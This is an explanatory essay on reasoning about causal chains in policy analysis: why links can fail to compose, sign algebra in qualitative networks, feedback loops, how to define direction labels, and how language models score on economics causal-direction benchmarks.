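Even when every link in a chain certainly holds, the first event may not cause the last. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, argues that causation is not transitive, meaning that A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. He uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks, and it passes over his head. The hiker would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, and he would not have survived if he had not ducked. Yet nobody would say that the falling boulder caused him to survive.

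The same thing can happen with a policy. Suppose a charge threatens to keep customers away from the centre, so the city cuts taxes for the shops there and they stay open. The charge caused the tax cut, and the tax cut kept the shops open, but the conclusion of the chain, "the charge keeps shops open", is wrong.

Some philosophers defend transitivity. David Lewis built it into his definition of causation, partly to handle cases where a backup cause is waiting. In Hitchcock's version, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died anyway, so the death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, even though the shot plainly caused it. Lewis connects the shot to the death through a step in between, the bullet in flight. Hitchcock thinks we can explain this case without transitivity. If we imagine that the trainee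 doesn't shoot and the supervisor still holds her fire, the victim lives, which shows that the shot mattered. He finds no comparable way to connect the boulder with the hiker's survival.

A city doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it wants to know how an indicator would differ with and without the charge. By that measure, the boulder had no effect on the hiker's survival, and the trainee had no effect on the victim's death. But the analyst has to estimate the effect of the first event in the chain on the last, and can't assume it from the links.

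*ReCo* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes two common ways a chain can fail. In a threshold effect, A causes B, but not enough of it to cause C. Swimming in the sea makes people swallow salt water, and salt water causes dehydration, but a swimmer swallows tens of millilitres and dehydration takes hundreds. In scene drift, the links belong to different situations. A video game can start a dispute, and a dispute can earn someone a red card, but only if the dispute happens in a football match.

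Suppose a city can turn a car lane into a bus lane without causing queues only if traffic falls by 20 percent. A planner might write that a congestion charge will reduce traffic, that less traffic makes room for a bus lane, and that a bus lane speeds up buses. Each statement is true, but if the charge reduces traffic by only 10 percent, the city gets no bus lane.

The asthma chain may have a similar gap in New York, where the toll probably cleaned the air much less than Stockholm's tax did. There may be no threshold in between, but any benefit would be small, and the label "decrease" alone wouldn't show how small.

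Breaks like these are common when a program joins links from different texts. Xiong and colleagues assembled 1,400 English chains of five events this way and had three annotators mark where each chain first broke. The sizes of their datasets imply that 79 percent of the chains held through two links and 57 percent through three. Their test scores imply that only 55 of the 224 chains in the test set, or 25 percent, held through all four. That 25 percent is what we would expect if each link had about a 70 percent chance of holding. A language model that has the whole chain so far as input when it writes the next link may well do better.

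Xiong and colleagues also trained a program to detect the breaks. It classified 71.8 percent of the English test cases correctly, but calling every chain reliable would have scored 65.7 percent. The program builds on BERT, a language model from 2018, so a current model could probably find more breaks.

### Why a longer chain feels more likely

Readers easily overlook how the risk builds up, because each added step makes the story easier to picture. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 paper, they described asking some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within a year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. People gave higher estimates when the question mentioned the earthquake, although every flood that follows a Californian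 earthquake is also a flood in North America. The rule they broke is

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

"The charge will cut traffic, clean the air and so reduce asthma attacks" therefore can't be more likely than "asthma attacks will fall". Hearing about a mechanism can justify more confidence in the short claim, for instance if the reader had never thought of air pollution, but the long claim still can't be more likely than the short one.

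This is a problem for any evaluation that asks people to rate whole chains for plausibility, because raters may score a chain higher for details that should lower its score. An evaluator can reduce the effect by asking raters about the final outcome before they see the chain, and then about each link separately.

### Multiplying and adding signs

Michael Wellman introduced a way to combine signs without knowing any sizes, in *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990). In such a network, each link has a sign in place of a number. The link from A to B is positive if

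Pr(b | a, x) − Pr(b | not a, x) ≥ 0 for every x

Here a and b stand for high values of A and B, and x for any combination of values of B's other direct causes. For a positive link, a higher A must therefore never make a high B less likely, whatever values those other causes take. A link is negative if the difference is never above zero, and its sign is 0 if the difference is always zero. Its sign is a question mark, for "ambiguous", if the direction varies or nobody knows it.

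Renooij and van der Gaag (2013) explain in *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* that signs multiply along a path and add up where parallel paths meet.

| Signs | Along one path | Across parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| + and + | + | + |
| + and − | − | ? |
| − and − | + | − |
| + and 0 | 0 | + |
| − and 0 | 0 | − |
| + and ? | ? | ? |
| 0 and ? | 0 | ? |

A congestion charge affects bus crowding along two paths. It increases the number of bus passengers, which increases crowding, so the sign of that path is + × + = +. It also raises revenue, which pays for more frequent buses, which reduce crowding, so the sign of that path is + × + × − = −. Adding + and − gives "?", meaning that the signs alone don't determine whether crowding rises or falls.

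The revenue path also shows how demanding the definition is. Raising the charge increases revenue only until it deters so many drivers that revenue falls. If the network has to cover every possible level of the charge, the link from the charge to revenue is already ambiguous.

According to *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* (2013), an ambiguous sign also spreads through most of the network once it appears, although often only a few nodes are involved in the conflict that produced it. The paper proposes finding the pivot node, whose sign, once known, would settle the sign of the effect of interest. If crowding makes some commuters return to their cars, the change in their number is ambiguous only because the change in crowding is, so the analyst should find out what happens to crowding before studying the commuters.

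Renooij and van der Gaag try to settle more conflicts by distinguishing strong links from weak ones. They choose a cut-off δ between 0 and 1, and call a link strong if it changes the probability of its effect by at least δ. In their medical example, antibiotics reduce diarrhoea by curing typhoid but can also cause it by disturbing the gut's bacteria. The typhoid path has two strong links, so it lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least δ², while the bacteria path has two weak links and raises it by at most δ². The antibiotics therefore never increase the overall risk of diarrhoea.

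The method is less helpful when the paths differ in length. With δ = 0.3, two strong links in a row guarantee an effect of only 0.09, while a single weak link may have an effect of up to 0.3. The bus example has two links on one path and three on the other, so calling links strong or weak may not be enough to tell which path has the larger effect.

### What the sizes decide

Suppose an analyst has a number for each link, on a common scale, and the effects are linear. The numbers then multiply along a path just as the signs do:

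passengers: 0.8 × 0.25 = +0.20

revenue: 0.5 × 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.15

total: 0.20 − 0.15 = +0.05

With these numbers, the charge makes buses slightly more crowded. Suppose extra passengers increase crowding by 0.17 instead of 0.25, perhaps because many of them travel outside rush hour. The passenger path then falls to about 0.14, the total becomes −0.01, and the label changes from "increase" to "decrease". The label changes when this link drops below 0.1875, so even if every other number is exact, the analyst has to know the link to within about 0.06 to be sure of the label.

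Without the sizes of the effects, "ambiguous" is often the only label that a chain can justify. A model's answer of "increase" may be right, but the reason for it must come from outside the graph, such as from a study of bus crowding in another city. Rough sizes can help. *From Qualitative to Quantitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) replaces signs with ranges of numbers, which an analyst can narrow as evidence comes in. If the passenger path lies between 0.15 and 0.25 and the revenue path between −0.20 and −0.10, the total is between −0.05 and +0.15, so the label stays ambiguous. If later evidence narrows the revenue path to between −0.14 and −0.10, the total must be positive.

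A language model will readily estimate the size of a causal effect when asked. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, tested how accurate such estimates are on seven published causal graphs with 4 to 13 variables, on subjects such as food security, lake algae and credit card spending. For each variable, the prompt listed its direct causes, the units and the possible range of values, and the model wrote a linear equation. The researchers compared the coefficients in these equations with the published ones. They ran each of four models 25 times on every graph.

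One of the equations they print, for yearly income, adds $15,000 for every year of age. The accompanying explanation describes this as "a plausible rate of income growth in many careers". For a 40-year-old who rents a home, the equation predicts an income of $500,000. The effect of age has the right sign but is absurdly large. The prediction still falls within the range given in the prompt, which went up to $5 million.

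Raw errors depend on the units, so Yamaoka and colleagues also scaled the coefficients to compare only their signs and relative sizes, which is what the bus example requires. On this measure, 0 is a perfect match, and reversing every sign for one variable would give 2. GPT-5.4's average error was 0.11 on the food security graph. On a graph about vocabulary, it was 1.76, and the other three models did worse. Errors add up across the variables in a graph, which puts larger graphs at some disadvantage.

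The three larger models also gave different coefficients from run to run, even at temperature zero, the setting that should make their output most repeatable. When the researchers added a false link to the spending graph, three models' errors grew in all four versions tested, while GPT-5.4's shrank. Because GPT-5.4's estimates improved when the graph contained a mistake, its original estimates probably had little basis.

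These results may understate what is possible now, because GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off and stronger models have since appeared. None of the seven graphs describes a public policy. For a policy such as a congestion charge, an analyst can take many of the effect sizes from evaluations in Stockholm or New York and use the model's estimates only for effects nobody has measured.

### Feedback and returning traffic

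Acyclic graphs such as PPCR-IM's leave out feedback, which occurs on real roads. A road charge reduces traffic, which makes journeys faster, so some drivers decide to pay the charge and return.

Suppose a charge would keep 20,000 cars a day out of the centre if journey times stayed the same, and that for every 1,000 cars that stay away, faster roads bring back 300. When 20,000 cars leave, 6,000 return. Their return slows the roads again, so 1,800 of them give up, and so on in ever smaller steps. The final reduction is

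20,000 / (1 + 0.3) = 15,385 cars a day

A graph that stops at "less traffic" would overstate the reduction by 30 percent. In general, if D is the effect without feedback and g is the product of the link strengths around the loop, the final effect is

D / (1 − g)

Here g is −0.3. A loop with a negative g is called balancing because it counteracts the original change, and one with a positive g is called reinforcing. For example, if more passengers lead the city to run more buses, which attract more passengers, a g of +0.3 would turn 20,000 cars into about 28,600. If g reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and the change keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

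In this simple linear model, a balancing loop shrinks the effect but can't reverse it, so the label "decrease" is still correct even though the size is wrong. Delays make the effect vary over time. If drivers take a year to notice the faster roads, traffic will fall sharply and then partly recover, so the measured effect will be larger after six months than after three years. An acyclic graph can represent this if its nodes have dates, such as "traffic in the first year" and "traffic in the third year", but PPCR-IM's nodes don't.

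### Tests on causal loop diagrams

Practitioners of system dynamics simulate how feedback changes systems over time. They draw causal loop diagrams, in which each link is marked positive or negative and a chain of links can lead back to its starting point. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, built a tool that has language models draw such diagrams. During development, they noticed that the models tended to write long causal chains with no feedback, so they added stronger instructions to include it.

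The researchers asked 11 models, now outdated, to explain either road rage or the American Revolution while obeying limits on the number of variables and feedback loops. Having too few loops remained the most common failure, accounting for 40 of the 66. The models had no trouble including particular variables when told to, so a user can get a requested variable into a diagram more reliably than a requested loop.

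In a separate set of 24 tests, GPT-4o found every link in simple descriptions but failed 14 tests because it got the sign of a link wrong. Each time, it labelled a link negative when the sentence had the form "the less X, the fewer Y". Such a link is positive because the two quantities move together. In a policy chain with many reductions, such as less traffic and fewer attacks, this error could easily reverse the final label.

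Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, report results for seven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Task | Tests | Share passed, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a plain description into a diagram | 24 | 83–100% |
| Add links to an existing diagram | 8 | 63–100% |
| Follow instructions about variables and loops | 18 | 67–89% |
| Work out the main mechanisms of a real situation | 3 | 0–33% |

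The description and addition tasks use made-up nouns, so a model can't rely on what it already knows and only has to convert sentences into links. In the mechanism task, the model reads a short background text about a real situation, such as a pandemic, and must include the variables and links that experts consider essential.

The low scores on mechanisms are weaker evidence than they look. There were only three tests, so a score of 33 percent means that a model passed one. A single missing link or wrong sign also fails the whole test. If a test required eight links and a model got each one right with a probability of 0.85, it would pass only 27 percent of the time. But extra links don't affect the score, so a model could pass with a diagram that included many false ones.

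In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) ran the same 53 tests on more models, and none passed more than two of the three mechanism tests. In the hardest description test, a cause works through an intermediate step that the text doesn't state. When adding to existing diagrams, most of the models Leitch ran on his own computer dropped old links and invented new ones to close feedback loops that the text only hinted at. Telling a model to include more feedback could therefore produce loops that don't exist.

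Metcalf and Schoenberg recommend describing the system in detail, including any feedback loops the user suspects, so that the model only has to organize what it is given. A transport planner, for example, would tell the model that faster roads may bring drivers back, then check the evidence for that link like any other. This approach suits the models, which are good at turning text into diagrams, but the planner has to think of the loop.

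## Direction labels: increase, decrease, no effect or mixed

A direction label can be scored only after someone has specified the comparison, the group and the date. Without these, a chain that ends in "bus crowding: increase" can be both right and wrong. Crowding might rise on routes into the centre and fall elsewhere, or rise in the first winter and fall once the city's new buses arrive. It might also be higher than in a city without a charge but lower than in a city that bans cars.

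The effect is still the difference that the policy makes to an indicator Y, now averaged over a group g at a time t:

τ(g, t) = average over g of (Y with the policy − Y without it) at time t

The scorer also needs a threshold, δ, for the smallest change that matters. Hardly any policy leaves an indicator exactly where it would have been without the policy, so without δ the label "no effect" would almost never be true.

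| Label | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Increase | τ is above δ |
| Decrease | τ is below −δ |
| No effect | τ lies between −δ and δ |
| Mixed | τ is above δ for some of the groups or dates covered and below −δ for others |

A charge that cuts traffic by 5 percent on Saturdays and 15 percent on weekdays should be labelled "decrease", not "mixed", because only the size of the effect differs. Opposite effects can cancel out in a total. If half the sales in the centre are in shops that gain 4 percent and half are in shops that lose 4 percent, total sales stay the same, so the correct label is "no effect" for total sales and "mixed" for the shops.

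The table omits "unknown" because the four labels describe what happens in the city, while "unknown" describes the evidence. An analyst who writes "unknown" can't tell which of the four labels is true. Giving each label a probability, such as 50 percent for "increase" and 20 percent for "no effect", expresses the same doubt and also shows how likely the analyst thinks each label is.

### When "not significant" becomes "no effect"

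Studies usually report whether an estimate is statistically significant, meaning that such data would be surprising if the true effect were zero. A result may not be significant because the effect is tiny or because the study was too small to detect a large one. Suppose four studies estimate how a charge affects shop sales, and the city doesn't care about changes below 2 percent.

| Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Significant? | Justified label |
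|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3% | −0.8% to +1.4% | No | No effect |
| −4% | −10% to +2% | No | Unknown |
| −1% | −1.6% to −0.4% | Yes | No effect |
| −6% | −9% to −3% | Yes | Decrease |

The estimate of −4 percent is compatible with shops losing a tenth of their sales, but a scheme that turns "not significant" into "no effect" would give it the same label as the estimate of +0.3 percent.

Equivalence testing avoids this mistake. The researcher chooses a range that counts as practically zero and claims "no effect" only if the estimate is precise enough to rule out values outside it. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, applied such tests to the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in five leading economics journals. Even with generous ranges, 36 to 63 percent of the estimates failed the tests. In a set of 279 claims, more than 72 percent asserted that an effect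 was absent without mentioning statistical significance, effect size or a lack of evidence.

Abadie, in *Statistical Non-Significance in Empirical Economics*, shows that with the large data sets common in economics, an insignificant result can be more informative than a significant one. This fits Fitzgerald's argument, because large data sets tend to produce narrow intervals like the one around +0.3 percent. A label based on significance alone omits that interval. For example, when New York's health department found no significant effect of the toll on fine particles, the toll may have had no effect or one too small for the monitors to detect.

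The "ambiguous" label in Song and Li's PPCR-IM also merges two cases, policies that push an indicator in both directions and effects whose direction the model can't determine. Sign algebra uses the question mark in much the same way. Le and colleagues scored direction only on clear cases of benefit or harm, so their score doesn't measure whether a model can identify a neutral effect.

### How EconCausal builds its answer key

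*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models can predict the direction of effects that economists have measured. Each item consists of a treatment, an outcome, the sign of the effect and a short description of the setting. One item concerns the effect of an expansion of government spending on total output in the United States.

Lee and colleagues started with 5,006 working papers that later appeared in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and listed its causal claims. They kept claims that appeared in at least two readings and chose each claim's sign by majority vote. They also dropped purely theoretical papers and summarized each setting in at most 100 words. Three other models then scored every claim on six criteria, including whether the sign matched the paper's main estimate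 and whether the summary revealed the sign. This scoring removed 27.3 percent of the claims and left 10,490, from 2,595 papers.

Three economics professors, two of whom helped create the benchmark, checked 206 triplets taken from before the last step, in which models chose which triplets to keep. The professors approved 83.5 percent of the triplets they checked, and 86.6 percent of those the models later kept. About one in eight triplets in the final data may therefore have a flaw. The flaw is seldom in the sign, which the professors rated as at least mostly correct in 97.6 percent of all the triplets they checked.

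The four signs are "+", "−", "None" and "Mixed". "None" means that the study found no statistically significant effect, so it doesn't distinguish "no effect" from "unknown". *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) uses the same labels and defines "None" the same way. "Mixed" covers differences between groups, reversals over time and several other patterns, and its definition differs between stages. The instructions for the tested models define an effect as mixed if it "varies across subgroups or specifications", where a specification is one version of the statistical analysis. But the models checking the answer key had instructions to exclude effects that vary only across specifications.

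Lee and colleagues gave 19 models three tasks. In the first, a model receives only the setting, the treatment and the outcome. In the second, it also receives a related study and its sign. In the third, that sign is false.

When models were given only the setting, the best scores were 83.9 percent on the 947 economics questions (Gemini 3 Flash) and 83.1 percent on the 860 finance questions (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The average over all 19 models was 69 percent in economics and 67 percent in finance. Accuracy depended heavily on which answer was correct.

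| True sign | Setting only, economics | Setting only, finance | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 80.3% | 80.6% | 77.6% |
| − | 66.2% | 64.5% | 64.0% |
| Mixed | 13.7% | 24.9% | 35.2% |
| None | 18.1% | 10.0% | 19.2% |

Random guessing among the four signs would get 25 percent of each row right. The models scored below 25 percent on "None" in every task. Their average on "Mixed" is above 25 percent only because of the tasks that include a related study.

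### Accuracy next to a trivial rule

Le and colleagues' study of AI policies shows that accuracy can be misleading without a baseline. DeepSeek-V3 correctly predicted benefit or harm for 59 percent of 1,331 pairs of a policy and an affected group. Always predicting the most common outcome was right for 62 percent.

The rule isn't the better analyst, since it can never identify the rarer sign. Macro-F1 exposes this by calculating F1 for each label separately and then taking the plain average. For the rule, precision on the commonest sign is 0.62 and recall is 1, while F1 on the other sign is 0:

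macro-F1 = ½ × (2 × 0.62 × 1 / (0.62 + 1) + 0) = 0.38

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.56. Le and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 write each group's public reaction to the policy, then asked a second model to infer benefit or harm from that reaction. This raised accuracy to 62 percent but lowered macro-F1 to 0.43, so the gain in accuracy came largely from predicting the most common sign more often.

Lee and colleagues don't report the score for always answering "+" when models see only the setting, but it can be estimated from the results of their smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. That model had an accuracy of 0.570 and a macro-F1 of 0.183 on the economics questions. If 57 percent of the correct answers are "+", a program that always answers "+" would score 0.57 and 0.18. The model therefore almost certainly answered "+" to nearly every question.

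They did compare the models with a simple program that predicts the sign from the words in the question. Its accuracy was 46.5 percent in economics and 47.3 percent in finance. They take this as evidence that word cues alone can't explain the models' results, but the evidence is weak, because always answering "+" would beat the program by about ten points. However, they had tuned the program for macro-F1, which put it at a disadvantage on accuracy.

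A fairer way to read an accuracy score is to ask how much of the distance between the trivial rule and a perfect score a model covers:

skill = (accuracy − rule's accuracy) / (1 − rule's accuracy)

| Test | Accuracy | Trivial rule | Rule's accuracy | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconCausal economics, setting only, best model | 0.84 | Always "+" | about 0.57 | 0.63 |
| EconCausal economics, setting only, average model | 0.69 | Always "+" | about 0.57 | 0.28 |
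| EconCausal with a related study, average model | 0.75 | Copy the study's sign | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| AI policies, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | Always the commonest sign | 0.62 | −0.08 |

The average model appears to do better with a related study (0.75) than without one (0.69). But by this measure it adds less when it has the study, because a much better trivial rule is then available.

### Why models rarely answer "None" correctly

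Part of the failure on "None" comes from the question itself. Whether a study finds a significant effect depends on its sample size as well as on what the policy did, and a 100-word summary may not give the sample size. Suppose a charge raises shop sales by 3 percent, but the only study is too small to detect this. The answer key would list "None", and a model that answered "+" would be marked wrong even though sales did rise because of the charge.

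The scoring also discourages answering "None". A well-informed forecaster might give "+" a 45 percent chance of being the answer, "None" 30 percent, "−" 15 percent and "Mixed" 10 percent. To be right as often as possible, the forecaster should answer "+". If every question looked like this one, the forecaster would never answer "None" and would score zero on that label, even if those probabilities were correct. Asking for a probability for each label would distinguish this forecaster from a model that never considers "None".

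Lee and colleagues examined the probabilities that one older model, GPT-4o, assigned internally to the four labels. Its accuracy was 66 percent when given only the setting. They grouped its answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error, where 0 is perfect. When they calculated the error separately for each true label, it reached 0.84 for "None" in finance and 0.74 for "Mixed" in economics.

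Those figures exaggerate the problem, because splitting the questions by their true answer makes even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look bad. Suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure of "+" on 100 questions and is right on 80. On the other 20, the forecaster was 80 percent sure and always wrong, so the error for those questions alone is 0.8. Still, an error of 0.84 means that GPT-4o was usually very sure of a wrong answer, which probably reflects overconfidence in a model that is right only two thirds of the time.

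When they also removed the setting and let GPT-4o answer "Unknown", it did so for only 6.8 percent of the economics questions and 9.4 percent of the finance questions. How serious this is depends on how much the setting matters, which seems to be less than one might expect. In a separate test on 273 questions, the 19 models averaged 68.0 percent without the setting and 73.6 percent with it. A model can therefore get most of its score from knowing which way an effect usually runs. That knowledge is useful to a city planning a charge, but the city can't use it to tell whether it is an exception.

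### When a real study misleads

Many AI tools now look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval. Asked about a congestion charge in New York, a tool might find the Stockholm study and pass it to the model with the question. EconCausal's second task measures how models answer when they are given a finding from a different setting.

To build the task, Lee and colleagues looked for pairs of papers in which one cites the other and both belong to the same narrow field. A program picked out claims with similar treatments and outcomes, and a language model kept those that were economically comparable. This produced 415 pairs. In each pair, the model sees the sign found in a source study and has to predict the sign found in a target study. In one pair, the source is a randomized experiment on insurance subsidies in Jiangxi, China, and the target is a study of CommCare, a subsidized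 insurance exchange in Massachusetts.

The two studies have the same sign in 291 pairs, so copying the source's sign is right 70.12 percent of the time. The models averaged 74.75 percent accuracy. The table shows their accuracy when they were given no source, the related source, or an unrelated study that Lee and colleagues inserted as a placebo.

| Pairs | No source | Unrelated source | Related source |
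|---|---|---|---|
| Signs agree (291) | 83.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| Signs disagree (124) | 55.8% | 51.8% | 44.3% |

When the two studies had different signs, the related study lowered accuracy by 11.54 points, to 44.27 percent. The models gave the related study's sign almost as often as the correct one, in 44.06 percent of cases. Accuracy fell by 17.26 points in the 50 pairs where one study found an increase and the other a decrease.

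A sensible reader who knows that most related studies agree will lean towards the source's sign, and so will lose some accuracy on these pairs, where the source is an exception. The same reader should gain more than that on the pairs that agree, but the models didn't. Over all 415 pairs, their accuracy was 0.36 points lower with a related study than with none.

The averages imply how reliable a retrieved study would have to be. A related study adds 4.42 points when its sign is right for the target and costs 11.54 points when it is wrong. If s is the share of retrieved studies with the right sign, retrieval breaks even when

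4.42 × s = 11.54 × (1 − s), so s = 0.72

A tool that gets the sign right less often than this would make the average model worse, even if every study it finds is real and sound.

A few of the disagreements may not be real, because none of the questions used to match the claims explicitly covers whether both treatments go in the same direction. For example, a tax rise that reduced hiring and a tax cut that increased it could count as a disagreement, although the two findings support each other. Such pairs would still help detect a model that copies the sign from one finding to the other, because a careful reader would reverse it.

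Scores also varied widely around this average. On the pairs that disagree, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.1 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 47.6 percent and the small model Qwen3 8B scored 13.7 percent. Copying is therefore not inevitable for language models, and stronger models have since appeared.

Memory may explain part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead, however. Lee and colleagues showed the models 68 questions that gave only the setting and asked which paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named the title, an author and the journal for 78 percent of them, while the average for commercial models was 23 percent. The researchers found no reliable link between naming a paper and predicting its sign, though a model can remember a finding without remembering who published it. On 101 other pairs, whose target papers appeared after August 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall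 accuracy was 82.2 percent, down from 90.6 percent. The newer pairs also differ in other ways, so memory of the older papers is only one possible explanation for the drop.

The third task tests what happens when a tool misreports the study it found. With a false sign attached to the source, average accuracy was 58.7 percent, and in almost half of the cases a model's answer changed depending on which false sign it was given. In smaller tests with GPT-5 and Claude Haiku, more reasoning lowered accuracy on this task by an average of 9.7 points. Such errors could easily arise in practice, because papers report directions inconsistently. For this reason, Garg and Fetzer (2025) left the direction and significance of effects out of their main analysis, although they had collected both for their database of economics claims.

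Economists also find these questions hard. The three professors who had checked the triplets each answered ten questions per task, and Lee and colleagues compared them with the commercial models on the same questions.

| Task | Economists | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Setting only, economics | 35.6% | 55.8% |
| Setting only, finance | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Related study, all pairs | 70.0% | 68.9% |
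| Related study, signs disagree | 47.2% | 36.3% |
| Related study with a false sign | 23.3% | 50.3% |

The economists did better only where a real study pointed to the wrong direction, which is where judgment about the setting should matter most. This could be chance, since each task had only 30 answers, and fewer on the pairs that disagree. Many of the questions were also outside the professors' own specialities. The low score with false signs shows that people, too, trust what a source appears to report.

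A city can guard against copying by asking the model for the label before showing it any studies, and again afterwards. If the Stockholm study changes the label for New York's air from "no effect" to "decrease", an analyst should ask what similarity between the two cities would make the result carry over. Lee and colleagues had another model sort the mistakes in five models' explanations. In the second task, the most common problem was applying the source's finding without explaining why it would carry over, which appeared in 26 percent of the wrong answers.

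### An answer key that leans towards effects

EconCausal's signs come from published papers, and journals publish far more findings of an effect than findings of no effect. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, analysed about 100,000 articles from political science journals. Among articles that used statistics, fewer than 2 percent had abstracts that reported only null results, while over 90 percent had abstracts that highlighted a significant result. Null results should be common, because most tests in the field are too weak to detect the effects they look for. Briggs and colleagues estimate that a significant result is 10 to 100 times as likely to be published as a null one. Researchers cause part of this gap by abandoning null results or leaving them out of the abstract.

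Suppose researchers carry out 100 studies of how charges affect shop sales, and 40 find a significant effect. If journals print half of these 40 but only one in twenty of the other 60, the published record contains 20 studies with an effect and 3 without. In general, if s is the share of studies that find an effect and r is how many times likelier such a study is to appear, the share in print is

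r × s / (r × s + 1 − s) = 10 × 0.4 / (10 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.87

A model that always predicts an effect could score up to 87 percent against the published studies, but at most 40 percent against all the studies researchers carried out. EconCausal probably has an even smaller share of null results than the journals do, because it includes only claims that a paper presents as central, and papers tend not to present null results that way.

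Models learn from the same literature, so they may well share the bias. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 models research puzzles from recent papers and asked for hypotheses. Scientists had proposed a null hypothesis (that an expected effect would be absent) in only 0.8 percent of the papers, and every model proposed one much less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where scientists had proposed one, no model did. This is indirect evidence about direction labels, because proposing a hypothesis isn't the same as predicting a result. Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias as one explanation. They also considered the training that makes models agreeable to users, but models without that training didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses.

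If a model and its answer key are biased in the same direction, the test can't reveal the bias. Detecting it requires an answer key that includes failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes one based on a public registry of clinical trials. An evaluator would give models what researchers knew when each trial began, ask them to estimate its chance of success, and compare the estimates with the results. The paper predicts that models will be too optimistic, but it reports no test.

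Social scientists have a similar source in registered reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results. Briggs and colleagues cite research finding that 96 percent of ordinary psychology articles reported significant results, compared with 44 percent of registered reports. The equivalent for direction labels on policies would be a set of evaluations that governments had promised to publish before they knew the results.

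## Systematic error: intuition and ideology

Asking a model for the same direction label several times and combining the answers removes most of the random error, because different runs go wrong in different ways. It doesn't remove systematic error, which the runs repeat. The JCGM, an international committee that sets the vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of the error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when someone repeats a measurement, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably.

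Suppose a model's estimate of how much a charge cuts traffic is off by b + e, where b is the same in every run and e varies independently, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If an analyst averages n runs,

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

Averaging more runs reduces only the variation between runs, which may be small to begin with. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) ran the same forecasts twice with GPT-6 Astra. The two runs differed by an average of 0.011 standard deviations of the outcome, while the forecasts missed the published results by 0.098. Averaging would therefore remove very little of the error, although some of the remaining error is sampling noise in the studies.

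Direction labels from repeated runs have to be combined by vote instead of averaged. Voting makes the model's usual answer more likely to win, right or wrong. If a model chooses between two labels and each run is right with a probability of 0.7, a majority of nine independent runs is right 90 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority of nine is right only 27 percent of the time, and a majority of 99 only 2 percent.

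Runs of one model are also rarely independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives a formula for how many independent votes N runs are worth when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, eight runs are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of runs is worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3.

### Findings that contradict intuition

He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, tested whether models make systematic errors about policies that had surprising results. The test uses 40 published policy evaluations, which He classified as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. Four models answered a question about each evaluation ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials.

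Fourteen of the cases were yes/no questions, such as whether a minimum wage increase had reduced employment. The models got 98.7 percent of these right, but always answering "no" would have scored 100 percent. In the other 26 cases, the models had to choose between "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change", and their accuracy fell to 69.3 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 94.3 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.6 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 61.7 percent and GPT-4.1 51.7 percent. Always answering "decrease" would have scored 54 percent, slightly better than GPT-4.1.

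Averaged across prompts, whether a case is intuitive seems to make no difference to accuracy on the direction questions. The models got 68.2 percent of the obvious cases right and 69 percent of the counter-intuitive ones. A difference appears when the results are separated by prompt. The scores for the 18 obvious cases are calculated from the reported scores for the counter-intuitive cases and for all 26 cases together.

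| Prompt | 8 counter-intuitive cases | Other 18 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 70% | 73% |
| The model is told it is an experienced econometrician | 65% | 48% |
| Think step by step | 84% | 97% |
| Step by step, with a fixed template | 85% | 98% |
| Some analysts say the policy had no effect | 42% | 31% |

The econometrician and sceptical-analyst prompts probably pushed models towards "no significant change", which was never the correct answer to a direction question. They lowered accuracy more on the 18 other cases than on the counter-intuitive ones, so the average hid the effect of intuition. With step-by-step prompting, the models still got 16 percent of the counter-intuitive answers wrong, compared with about 3 percent of the others. By He's figures, this prompting added 26.7 points on obvious cases but only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones.

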